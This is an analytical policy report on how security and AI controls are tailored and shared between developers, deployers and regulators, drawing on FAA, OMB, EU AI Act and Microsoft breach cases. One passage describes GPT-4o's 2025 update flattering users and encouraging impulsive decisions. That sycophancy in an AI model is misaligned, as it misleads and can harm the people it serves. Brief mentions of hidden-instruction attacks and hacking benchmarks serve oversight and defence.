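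These cases are quite different from the contracting office's decision to drop an enhancement for availability. That office knew its own system, recorded a reason that anyone could check, and had approval from an official who could see the same facts. NIST published its reason for leaving out the NFO controls, but the reason rested on a guess about thousands of companies it had not inspected. The officials who accepted Microsoft's plan signed a document that lacked the most important fact. The FAA's records of its systems were out of date. In the NIST, Microsoft and FAA cases, somebody needed to check whether the paperwork was accurate, and requiring more of it would not have helped much.

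We also can't tell from these cases how often tailoring goes wrong. The inspector general returned to the FAA because the earlier audit had found problems, and reporters heard about the escorts from people who were worried about the practice. When an agency removes a control sensibly and nothing bad happens, nobody has a reason to write a report. The FAA's figures can also be read more favourably, since by its own records it had fully implemented 88.7% of the controls. That is respectable for ageing equipment that must run day and night, although the percentage counts a missing penetration test the same as a missing form.

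Some audits are favourable, but they tend to examine procedures. In July 2026 GAO found that the FAA's process for authorising systems matched all the key federal and industry practices GAO had identified for reducing cybersecurity risks. Two months later, GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the FAA had not completed its risk assessments or updated its security documentation for jamming and spoofing, in which attackers block or fake radio signals. Both findings can be true, because an agency can have a sound procedure and still not have applied it to a particular threat.

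A proper test of tailoring would compare later breaches and outages in systems whose owners had removed controls for well-documented reasons with those in similar systems that had kept the full baseline. Federal auditors mostly check whether an agency has the controls on its list, so their reports are much better at identifying missing controls than at showing whether the gaps did any harm. There is therefore little direct evidence that careful tailoring works, except that agencies do it all the time and the known disasters have other causes.

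Refusing to tailor also has drawbacks, which are easier to overlook because no inspector general audits them. Some FAA systems can't meet the full high baseline without being replaced. Many organisations told NIST that the number of security frameworks already overwhelmed them, and SP 800-171 makes no allowance for small companies, because the information needs the same protection whoever holds it. If NIST had imposed the whole moderate baseline on a machine shop with ten employees, the shop might have given up defence work or falsely reported having some of the controls. Falsely reporting a control is worse than openly removing it, because the next person to read the record will rely on it.

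The record gives little reason to give up tailoring, but it supports three conditions on it. Someone other than the system's owner should be able to challenge a rating that is too low. An organisation that leaves out a control because another party provides it should name that party and check that it does. Whoever approves a substitute control should know which threat the original was meant to stop.

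### How far the comparison with AI holds

The problem of assumed controls is almost the same in AI. A hospital may assume that the developer has tested how well the model handles drug doses, while the developer assumes that a doctor will read every summary. NIST takes a similar risk in its AI overlays when it assumes that the moderate baseline is already in place. The remedy in Revision 3 of SP 800-171 would also suit AI. Whoever tailors the controls would have to require each one, name another control that covers it, or explain why nobody needs it.

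Ratings are likely to cause more trouble with AI than they did at the FAA. The FAA had a written standard defining high impact, and it still rated dozens of air traffic systems too low for years. Deployers of AI have no standard as authoritative, and they often rate themselves, as a bank does with the Treasury's questionnaire. They have the same incentive as the system owners who appealed. They also have less time to correct mistakes, since a nine-year correction would span many generations of general-purpose models.

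The escorts are also relevant to AI because many proposed AI controls rely on a person checking what the model produces, much as the escorts checked what engineers produced. The escorts' check was weak because the engineers knew far more than they did. A doctor who reads an AI-written discharge summary is in a better position, since the doctor knows the patient and the medicine. An office worker who approves an AI agent's commands may be in the same position as the escorts, with the work recorded and witnessed as theirs was. The Defense Department's revised rule could apply to AI too. A human check should count as a compensating control only if the person has the skill and time to recognise the mistakes it is supposed to catch.

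The comparison between cybersecurity and AI is looser in other respects. A security auditor can usually establish whether a scan ran or a log exists. An auditor of AI may find that a hospital tested its model for bias but be unable to judge whether the test was any good, because experts have not agreed on how to test for bias. Checking that controls are present would then miss more than it does in cybersecurity. Much of the harm from AI can also occur without an attacker, whereas NIST chose its security controls largely with attackers and breakdowns in mind.

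Gaps in controls are easier to close in AI when a developer hosts its own model and is responsible for the control, because one fix serves every customer and could be made in weeks. The FAA has to work through 361 controls on each of 45 systems, many of them old and unlike one another. If deployers are responsible for a control, the work is more like the FAA's, and thousands of organisations have to do it.

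Most of those organisations also work under less scrutiny than a federal agency. The FAA must keep security plans, and an inspector general has the legal right to read them and return five years later. A private clinic that uses a chatbot may have neither a plan nor an inspector. The digital escorts worked on Defense Department systems that had a security plan, a paid assessor and annual reviews, yet the department's leaders didn't hear of the escorts for nearly ten years.

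## Have sector bodies been able to assess and tailor AI risks?

The Treasury's framework came from one sector where conditions were favourable. A much wider test began in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess AI risks in all their sectors.

### Seventeen assessments in 90 days

The US government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, dams, health care and financial services, and gives each at least one lead agency. Biden's order gave the nine lead agencies 90 days to assess how AI could endanger their sectors and what would reduce the danger, and required them to repeat this every year. The agencies sent the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 17 assessments, covering the 16 sectors and one subsector.

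GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared the assessments with six activities drawn from federal guidance on risk:

| Activity | Result across the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Documenting the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identifying uses of AI in the sector | All 17 fully |
| Identifying potential risks | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluating the level of risk | None fully |
| Identifying mitigations | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
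| Linking mitigations to risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

The agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, and nearly all the agencies named safeguards such as backup systems and kill switches. Most also described the threats, the weaknesses an attacker or a fault might exploit, and the damage that could follow. But only one assessment addressed how likely that damage was, and none combined likelihood and damage into a level of risk.

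An agency that hasn't measured its risks has trouble deciding which to deal with first and tailoring its controls. The contracting office could drop CP-2(1) because it knew which risk the control addressed and how small that risk was. Ten of the 17 assessments did not connect their safeguards to particular risks, so nobody could use them to justify removing or replacing a safeguard.

The agencies blamed the deadline, and most added that uses of AI were changing quickly and that little data existed. They had also followed a DHS template that did not include likelihood, level of risk or links between risks and mitigations, so GAO was partly criticizing them for the template's omissions. GAO did not reveal which sector produced which assessment, so we can't tell whether the finance sector's was better than the water sector's.

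The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that coordinates the sectors, issued a better template in August 2024. In it, CISA asked agencies to match mitigations to uses of AI and express risks as percentages or rankings, but the template still did not fully cover likelihood. DHS promised further guidance by the end of March 2025.

The annual assessment requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the month the second round was due. DHS later told GAO that it had paused a related memorandum on infrastructure security while the administration reviewed the policy. In February 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation to fix the guidance as open, and DHS's estimated completion date was 31 March 2027, more than three years after the agencies submitted their first assessments.

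The first round had some use. CISA read the assessments together, and in April 2024 DHS published safety guidelines for infrastructure owners that drew on CISA's findings. One common finding was that attackers could use AI to improve their existing cyberattack methods. An agency looking only at dams could have worried about this without knowing that agencies for other sectors did too.

### How an agency decides that a use is high-impact

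Federal agencies also tailor controls for the AI they use themselves, under rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo to agency heads, classifies a use of AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

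OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact when AI is a principal basis for what the agency does. They include diagnosing patients, deciding who gets benefits, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and running safety-critical parts of infrastructure. An agency has to apply seven practices to a high-impact use:

- test it before deployment
- complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review
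- monitor it for harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give people affected by its decisions a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback

The agency can rebut the presumption by having an official write down why a listed use does not meet the definition and notify the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official. The agency must publish a summary of the decision, and OMB can ask to see it. Small, short pilots are exempt from the seven practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies should still apply the practices where they can.

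Suppose a federal hospital uses a general-purpose model to draft discharge summaries. OMB allows a use to be high-impact with or without human oversight, so a doctor's involvement doesn't settle whether this use qualifies. An official has to judge how much the doctor relies on the draft, which may vary from one doctor to the next. The official could argue that the doctor's own judgement is the principal basis for treatment and that the draft merely saves typing. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs its own hospitals, lists a use called "Summarization of Clinical Data" as high-impact, according to Government Executive (2026).

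The chief AI officer can still waive particular practices for a high-impact use by finding in writing that following them would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate the decision, must renew it every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. Unlike NIST's rules on compensating controls, the waiver rules don't require a substitute for the missing practice.

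### Very different answers from similar agencies

The latest consolidated inventory, for 2025, covers 41 agencies but excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 3,611 uses in it, of which agencies rated 445, or 12%, as high-impact. OMB presumes another 110 to be high-impact, but agencies decided they were not, which is about one for every four they rated as high-impact.

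The share varies enormously from one agency to another.

| Agency | Reported uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Some of this difference arises because agencies do different work. NASA says that most of its uses are still in research. The figure for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is harder to explain, since OMB's definition covers human health and safety. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reported that both of the department's high-impact uses are still in development, and that it decided 13 other uses were not high-impact even though OMB presumes they are.

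One of the 13 is a tool that extracts information about the parents of children whom border officials have separated from their families. HHS labelled it as affecting safety in 2024, but in 2025 decided that the tool only extracts key facts from notices, so its output is not a principal basis for any decision. That may be correct, but a missing or wrong fact about a parent could affect what staff do next. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, complained that the public gets only a two-sentence justification. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions, and outsiders can't tell from the inventory whether HHS has misclassified anything.

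Other agencies have used the same argument. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. It found that 175 uses kept a high-risk label and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses gained the label.

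Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that agencies can find it very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, because people and software usually work together. She thinks it is much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would cover the discharge summaries and the tool for separated families, but it would also require full impact assessments for many trivial uses, such as software that sorts post. Some threshold is necessary, but the present one leaves a lot to the judgement of the agency that wants to use the tool.

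### What happened at the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the practices to their high-impact uses or stop using the AI. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards. AI Analytics found that agencies left each safeguard blank for about 71% of all high-impact uses, but its count includes uses not yet deployed, for which OMB did not require an answer. A blank also doesn't prove that an agency skipped the safeguard.

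Some agencies used the deadline to catch up. VA filled in the missing fields for 90 deployed uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and moved four others back into development or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. But the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no update when FedScoop published *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

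Other agencies removed the high-impact rating, which meant the seven practices no longer applied. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records system, and the Energy Department did it for two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Hardly any agency used a waiver. The Energy Department had one for the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos, even though it had not rated that tool as high-impact.

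The rules may explain part of this pattern. A waiver removes one practice at a time, and the chief AI officer has to renew it each year, whereas a less senior official can remove all seven practices by rebutting the rating in a written note. The FAA's system owners had a similar reason to seek lower ratings. Waivers may become more common now that the deadline has passed, but disputing the rating will still be an easier way to avoid a practice.

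### How agencies classify chat assistants

Neither the presumption nor the inventory has a category for general-purpose chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. Agencies classify what staff do with an assistant, and they have to report little about most office work. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 20 common uses of commercial AI that an agency can report collectively, including writing first drafts, summarising long reports, improving prose and generating code. The agency certifies that it uses AI for the task, and it can report the task once even if many offices do it. It must report separately any use it decides is high-impact.

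A single inventory entry can therefore cover a very large number of people. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies reported giving at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

OMB had a sensible reason for this, since an agency can't write a separate entry every time somebody asks Copilot to shorten an email. But employees decide what to use the assistant for, often several times an hour. The same person may use it to summarise a long report in the morning and a disability claim in the afternoon, and the summary of the claim may shape the decision. That use could be high-impact under OMB's definition, but the agency can't rate it without knowing about it.

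The two Oak Ridge uses that the Energy Department downgraded were Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365. The department did not explain the change to FedScoop. Either rating is defensible, because the assistant is harmless in most of its uses but could matter a great deal in a few. A high rating would impose extra controls on every routine email, while a low one would omit them even when an employee uses the assistant on a disability claim. OMB also told agencies to write general policies on acceptable use of generative AI. For most chat assistants, such a policy is probably more practical than a rating, though it depends on thousands of employees following it.

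### The EU's argument over machines

In Europe the dispute has been about who should write the rules for AI inside products. Some of this AI keeps people safe, for example by stopping a factory press when it detects a hand. The original AI Act divided the EU's product safety laws into two lists. For products covered by the first list, including machinery, toys and medical devices, makers of high-risk AI had to comply with both the Act and the product law. For products covered by the second, including aircraft, the product law would govern, and the EU would add the Act's requirements to it over time.

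The Commission proposed the delay to high-risk duties in November 2025 as part of a wider package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, already agreed on the delay, but Parliament wanted to move every product on the first list to the second, and the Council resisted. The negotiations collapsed over the product laws on 28 April 2026, according to techUK's *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026).

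Supporters of the move objected to making manufacturers prove the same machine safe twice. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from a technology industry association, estimated that a typical small or medium-sized firm would save up to €600,000 in the first year. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reported that Germany, which has a large machinery industry, also pushed hard to limit the Act's reach. But the Act already allowed manufacturers to include their assessment of AI risks in their existing procedures, which should have removed some of the duplication even without the move.

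Opponents said product laws were not designed for the ways AI goes wrong. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, and 33 other signatories, including doctors, hospitals and bodies that certify products, wrote to the EU institutions in April. BEUC's *Preserving the scope of the AI Act* (2026) warned of more fragmentation and of gaps in protection for patients and children. A machinery inspector who knows how a guard fails may have no way to test whether a vision system recognises dark-skinned hands as reliably as pale ones. BEUC's argument is stronger for duties on deployers, the organisations that use a product. In July, its *The AI Act must keep regulating AI embedded medical devices* (2026) pointed out that medical-device law has no equivalent to the AI Act's duties on deployers.

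The negotiators reached a compromise on 7 May, and the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect in late July. Machinery moved to the second list. Medical devices and radio equipment stayed on the first, though the medical technology industry is still asking for its products to be taken off it. The Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law that give protection consistent with the AI Act, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the duty is weaker for aviation, where EU rule-makers only have to take the AI Act's requirements into account.

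For products that stayed on the first list, the Commission can waive specific requirements of the Act if the product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until August 2027 to specify where this applies. As with NIST's revised list for defence contractors, someone must identify the rule that provides the protection before dropping a requirement.

The same law that gave machinery its own rules also moved some supervision from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office. The Office now has sole charge of supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group made both. That should cover many developers' own chatbots, with exceptions where a sector already has specific supervision. A bank that builds a complaints tool on another company's model still answers to national authorities.

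None of this yet shows whether rules for one sector can handle AI well. The Commission has not yet written the machinery requirements, and manufacturers don't have to meet them until 2028.

### Which problems would outlast a bigger budget

Several of the failures look fixable. The infrastructure agencies could have done better with more than 90 days and a complete template, and federal agencies can fill in blank fields. But staff are scarce. Brookings found that just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the federal government had advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills. More time alone may not be enough either. Anex-Ries noted that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024, when the Biden administration introduced its version, and some still missed a deadline two years later.

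Self-rating is a different problem that more money would not solve, since the incentive to rate low is the same in health as in tax. Companies in the EU can similarly decide that a system in a high-risk area is not high-risk. They must document the decision and register the system in a public database, although AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* criticises the new law for reducing the information they must enter. Governments could fix much of this by having an outside reviewer check a sample of the low ratings, without changing how they divide work between sectors.

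The infrastructure assessments also depended on a single presidential order, and the next president cancelled it. A sector regulator with its own legal duty to assess AI would have been harder to stop, which supports giving sector bodies real powers.

Likelihood is a more lasting problem for agencies working sector by sector. Estimates of ordinary malfunctions will improve with time, because a water company that runs an AI system for five years will learn how often it fails. But the lead agencies also had to consider attacks that use AI, whose likelihood depends partly on what the newest models can do and who can get them. A water agency knows what happens when the pumps stop, but it has no special knowledge of how much a new model helps an inexperienced hacker. Much of the answer would be the same for dams and banks, so even with unlimited budgets the agencies would mostly produce 17 estimates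 of the same thing.

Chat assistants don't fit the division either, because an assistant has no fixed purpose for a sector body to assess. More staff could review more uses, but the employee with the disability claim would still choose a new use without telling anyone.

The agencies described potential damage much better than they assessed its likelihood, which suggests a way to divide the work. A central body with access to the models could estimate how much they add to an attacker's abilities, and each sector could work out how an attack would affect its own systems, such as water pumps or payment networks. CISA was the obvious candidate for the central role in 2024, but its revised template did not close the gap in assessing likelihood, and the order that required the assessments is no longer in force.

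## Controls that deployers depend on the developer to run

Even a well-staffed sector body with good risk estimates can write a profile that its members can't carry out, because the company that supplies the technology runs some of the controls. When attackers broke into Microsoft's hosted email in 2023, even careful customers depended on controls they couldn't run themselves.

### One stolen key and 22 organisations

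In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators tied to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. They got into the accounts of the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and outside experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

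The hackers had a secret cryptographic key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. When a person signs in to Microsoft's email, an identity service issues a token, a digital pass that names the user, and signs it with such a key. The mail system checks the signature and opens the mailbox, so anyone who steals the key can make passes for other people without needing their passwords.

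That key should have stopped working long before 2023. Providers replace, or "rotate", their signing keys so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Microsoft had automated rotation for business customers but still rotated consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. It stopped rotating consumer keys altogether after a major outage in 2021 that it linked to the manual process. It had meant to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but the key stayed active, and no alarm warned staff about its age.

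A consumer key should not have opened government mail either. In 2018 Microsoft began publishing its consumer and business keys in one place, for applications that served both kinds of customer. A mail system using that list had to make two checks:

accept the token only if (the signature is valid) and (the key is allowed for this type of account)

Microsoft's shared code library made only the first check, but the developers who moved the mail system to the common list in 2022 assumed it made both, according to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). The mail system therefore accepted passes for government accounts even though the hackers had signed those passes with a consumer key. NIST's assumption about defence contractors had failed in much the same way, although in Microsoft's case everyone involved worked for the same company.

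The State Department discovered the break-in because it had paid for a premium licence that recorded access to each mailbox, and its staff had written their own rule for spotting unusual access. Few if any other victims had that log, and Microsoft couldn't supply the missing records because it had never collected them. The Commerce Department learned of the theft from Microsoft a week after the State Department raised the alarm. When Microsoft cancelled the key in late June, it shut the hackers out of every affected mailbox at once. By March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how they had obtained the key.

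The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It based this partly on competitors' practices. Google rotated keys automatically where it could and kept a record of many of the passes it issued, which helped it recognise forgeries. Amazon used keys that each worked only for a specific action. Better controls were available, but Microsoft's customers could not install them on Microsoft's systems.

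Each victim had its own accounts and access rules. Even if the State Department had rated its mail system high and carried out every control within its reach, the forged passes would still have worked, because its protection depended on a component it could neither inspect nor repair. Customers in this position are not helpless, since the department's own monitoring caught a theft that Microsoft had missed, but that monitoring required a log that Microsoft sold as an extra. The board recommended that cloud companies include such logs as standard.

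### Who can run which control

A hosted general-purpose model is a shared component of the same kind. The table sorts the main controls by who can run them when the developer keeps the weights on its own machines.

| Control | Who can run it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training data | Developer | The choice comes before any deployer has the model |
| Safety training | Developer | It changes the weights |
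| Testing before release | Developer | Deployers don't yet have access |
| Protecting the weights from theft | Developer | The weights are on its computers |
| Deciding which staff may use the tool | Deployer | It knows its staff and their jobs |
| Having a person review the output | Deployer | The reviewer needs to know the patient or customer |
| Testing on local cases | Deployer | It has the cases and knows the right answers |
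| Stopping use | Deployer | It decides what its own staff rely on |
| Resisting hidden instructions in documents | Both | The developer trains the model, and the deployer limits what the model can read and do |
| Detecting misuse and mistakes | Both | The developer can compare requests across customers, and the deployer sees the consequences |
| Managing updates | Both | The developer gives notice, and the deployer tests again |

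A hospital can't run any of the first four controls, even if a profile assigns one to it. It can only ask the developer for evidence, which is how the Treasury's framework treats outside suppliers. An auditor should record that as a different control, because a hospital with a certificate on file has not tested anything itself.

The shared controls need the most careful wording. Suppose the discharge-summary tool sometimes confuses two medicines with similar names. A hospital with one injured patient may blame the doctor who signed the summary, while the developer sees only an ordinary request and a plausible answer. If forty hospitals reported their errors, the developer could find the pattern and correct it, but no one is required to send those reports if the profile's only instruction to hospitals is to "monitor performance".

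### An update that reached everyone in two days

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people. It also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

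The cause was in the model's training, which no deployer could have changed. Developers refine a model by scoring its answers and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the effect of the main score, which had limited flattery.

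OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. A human check by the deployer might not have done better, because users are poor at noticing when a model is wrongly telling them what they want to hear.

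OpenAI had introduced the fault centrally and fixed it the same way. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem, and that night it changed the standing instructions sent with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. No sector regulator could have arranged a fix that quickly. But OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, so an office whose staff used ChatGPT for work had no reason to retest it that week.

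Some businesses using GPT-4o may not have been exposed in this episode. Willison pointed out in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that ChatGPT ran its own custom version of the model. A company that had built its product on a fixed, dated version could have avoided the change.

### Removing hacking material from training

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used an even earlier control. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was steadily improving at finding and exploiting software flaws. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage of training. It removed both for the public release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

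Moonshot then measured the difference. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test, which used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by the attacker. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the previous model's score.

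| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it took away only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, and the model still completed 81% of the tasks, which is a great deal of hacking ability to publish. A developer's choice of data also affects only its own model, so an attacker could instead use an open-weight rival from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

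According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said it did not want to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This aim is narrower than making the model harmless, and a modest reduction in hacking ability may be enough to meet it, since Moonshot reported that the best closed models remained ahead.

A control at this level also can't be tailored to each sector. A hospital loses nothing if its drafting tool is worse at attacking the Linux kernel, but a bank's security team might want that skill for checking its own systems. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets attention. Because the hospital and the bank would use the same weights, Moonshot had to choose a single level of hacking ability for both.

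### What developers must tell the companies that build on their models

Deployers who can't run the developer's controls need to know how well the developer ran them. The EU AI Act requires developers to give some of this information to businesses that build on their models. Under the European Commission's *Article 53* text, the information developers provide must also enable those businesses to meet their own duties under the Act, but developers may still protect their trade secrets.

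The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents of the documentation that a developer must give companies building on its model. These include the model's intended tasks, size, design, licence and supported formats, the rules on acceptable use, and information on the data used to train and test it. The list does not include safety test results. Regulators can ask for those results, but a company building a product has no equally clear right to them. The list also does not include advance notice of changes, although the developer must keep its documentation up to date.

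The difference matters most to companies with heavy duties of their own. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a hypothetical system for screening job applicants. The system uses another company's general-purpose model to read CVs, score candidates and draw up a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. The Act will require the supplier of such a system to manage its risks, document how it works, and show that its data are suitable and that it is accurate and secure, but the model's developer holds much of the evidence.

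Punzi and colleagues point out that developers owe product companies only part of the information they must prepare for regulators, and that the EU's code of practice does not close the gap. An employer that buys the system gets its information from the product company, which can't pass on what it never received. A recruiter may therefore be told to watch for unfair rankings without knowing what the model learned from or where it tends to fail, and a rejected applicant has little chance of a useful explanation.

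A company could argue that the general duty entitles it to any test results it needs to comply, and the developer could answer that the results are confidential. Punzi and colleagues suggest settling such disputes through the written agreements that the Act requires between suppliers and makers of high-risk systems. Few product companies have a pressing reason to insist on the results yet, because their own duties for high-risk systems will not start until 2027 or 2028, as *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) notes.

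### What developers disclose in practice

Public disclosure is patchy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, and the average was 41, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall occurred because the researchers had made the criteria for several items stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

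Developers usually publish test results, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. Six of the 13 developers in the index, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic facts about the model such as its size and design. The EU now requires developers to give those facts to companies that build on their models, but not to the public. Those companies may therefore know more than the index shows, and a low score doesn't prove that a developer is breaking the law.

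Developers that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher in the index, mostly because they said more about matters such as usage policies. *MÖVE* (2026), which scored the documentation of 39 models for the German public sector, found the same small advantage. Signatories did somewhat better on intended use, licensing and guidance for deployers, but hardly better on training data or efforts to reduce bias. The study advises public buyers not to treat a signature as a sign of thorough documentation. Both studies predate the Commission's enforcement powers, so practice may have improved since.

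Documentation helps a deployer only if it describes the model the deployer is using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that sell access to hosted models. Seven published safety test results with figures, but none of the nine gave outsiders enough information to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one the developer had tested. A hospital using one of these models would therefore be unable to tell whether the developer's safety report still applied.

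### When the deployer has the weights

A hospital that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own servers knows that the weights will be the same next month, and patient records need not leave the building. It can also do some of the developer's work, such as training the model further on its own cases. Companies already use open models in this way. Cursor, which makes programming tools, used an earlier Kimi model to help build its own coding agent, and the delivery company DoorDash gives some of its simpler work to another, according to Fortune (2026).

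A deployer that retrains a model becomes responsible for the result. Further training on discharge summaries might improve the drafts but also weaken the model's resistance to hidden instructions. The hospital could no longer rely on the original developer's safety tests and would have to repeat the important ones. Having the weights also does not reveal what data the model was trained on. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish weights, yet all three finished in the bottom half of the transparency index.

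Many deployers can't run the strongest open models themselves. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and a model that size needs specialised computers that a clinic won't have. The clinic would probably rent access from a hosting company, so it would depend on one company to train the model and another to run it. Abraham and Bucknall found that hosting companies did not fully disclose changes such as quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money and can alter the answers.

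Once a model's weights are released, the developer can no longer monitor its use or cut off an abuser. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. Filtering the training data is one of the few controls that remain in place after release. Training the missing skills back in takes data, computing power and expertise, whereas users can simply leave out a filter that runs alongside the model.

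Open weights therefore suit a capable deployer that is worried about its own service, but they make it harder to protect people from anyone else who downloads the model. A sector profile could reasonably recommend an open model to hospitals for reliability and privacy, but it would not control what those other users do with the model.

### How far contracts, fixed versions and local tests can help

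Supporters of the sector approach can answer much of this by pointing out that companies have long relied on suppliers they can't supervise. Those companies manage by negotiating terms, refusing unannounced changes and checking what they receive.

A contract can require the developer to share test results, give 90 days' notice of a new version, report serious faults and keep useful logs. Customers' demands seem to have some effect, since the three most transparent companies in the 2025 index all sell mainly to businesses. Small deployers have less leverage, but a hospital association or the company that makes the drafting tool could negotiate for hundreds of them. Such terms might also have helped in 2023, when a large customer could have made key rotation a condition of its contract with Microsoft, and anyone who checked would have found the old key. But a contract can't help with a fault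 that neither side has thought of. For example, OpenAI could not have shared the results of a sycophancy test it had never run.

Version pinning means requesting a specific version of a model instead of a general name that the developer can switch to a newer version. All nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented how to pin one. DeepSeek used the same general name for several successive models, so a product that requested that name would have changed each time without the product company doing anything.

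Even when a deployer pins a model version, the developer may still change the filters around the model, its standing instructions or the rules that decide which model handles a request. Abraham and Bucknall want developers to disclose any change that adds abilities, noticeably shifts behaviour or replaces an important component, and in some cases to test again. Developers also retire old versions, so the deployer will eventually have to move to a newer one. Pinning is still valuable because it delays that move and gives the deployer time to run its own tests.

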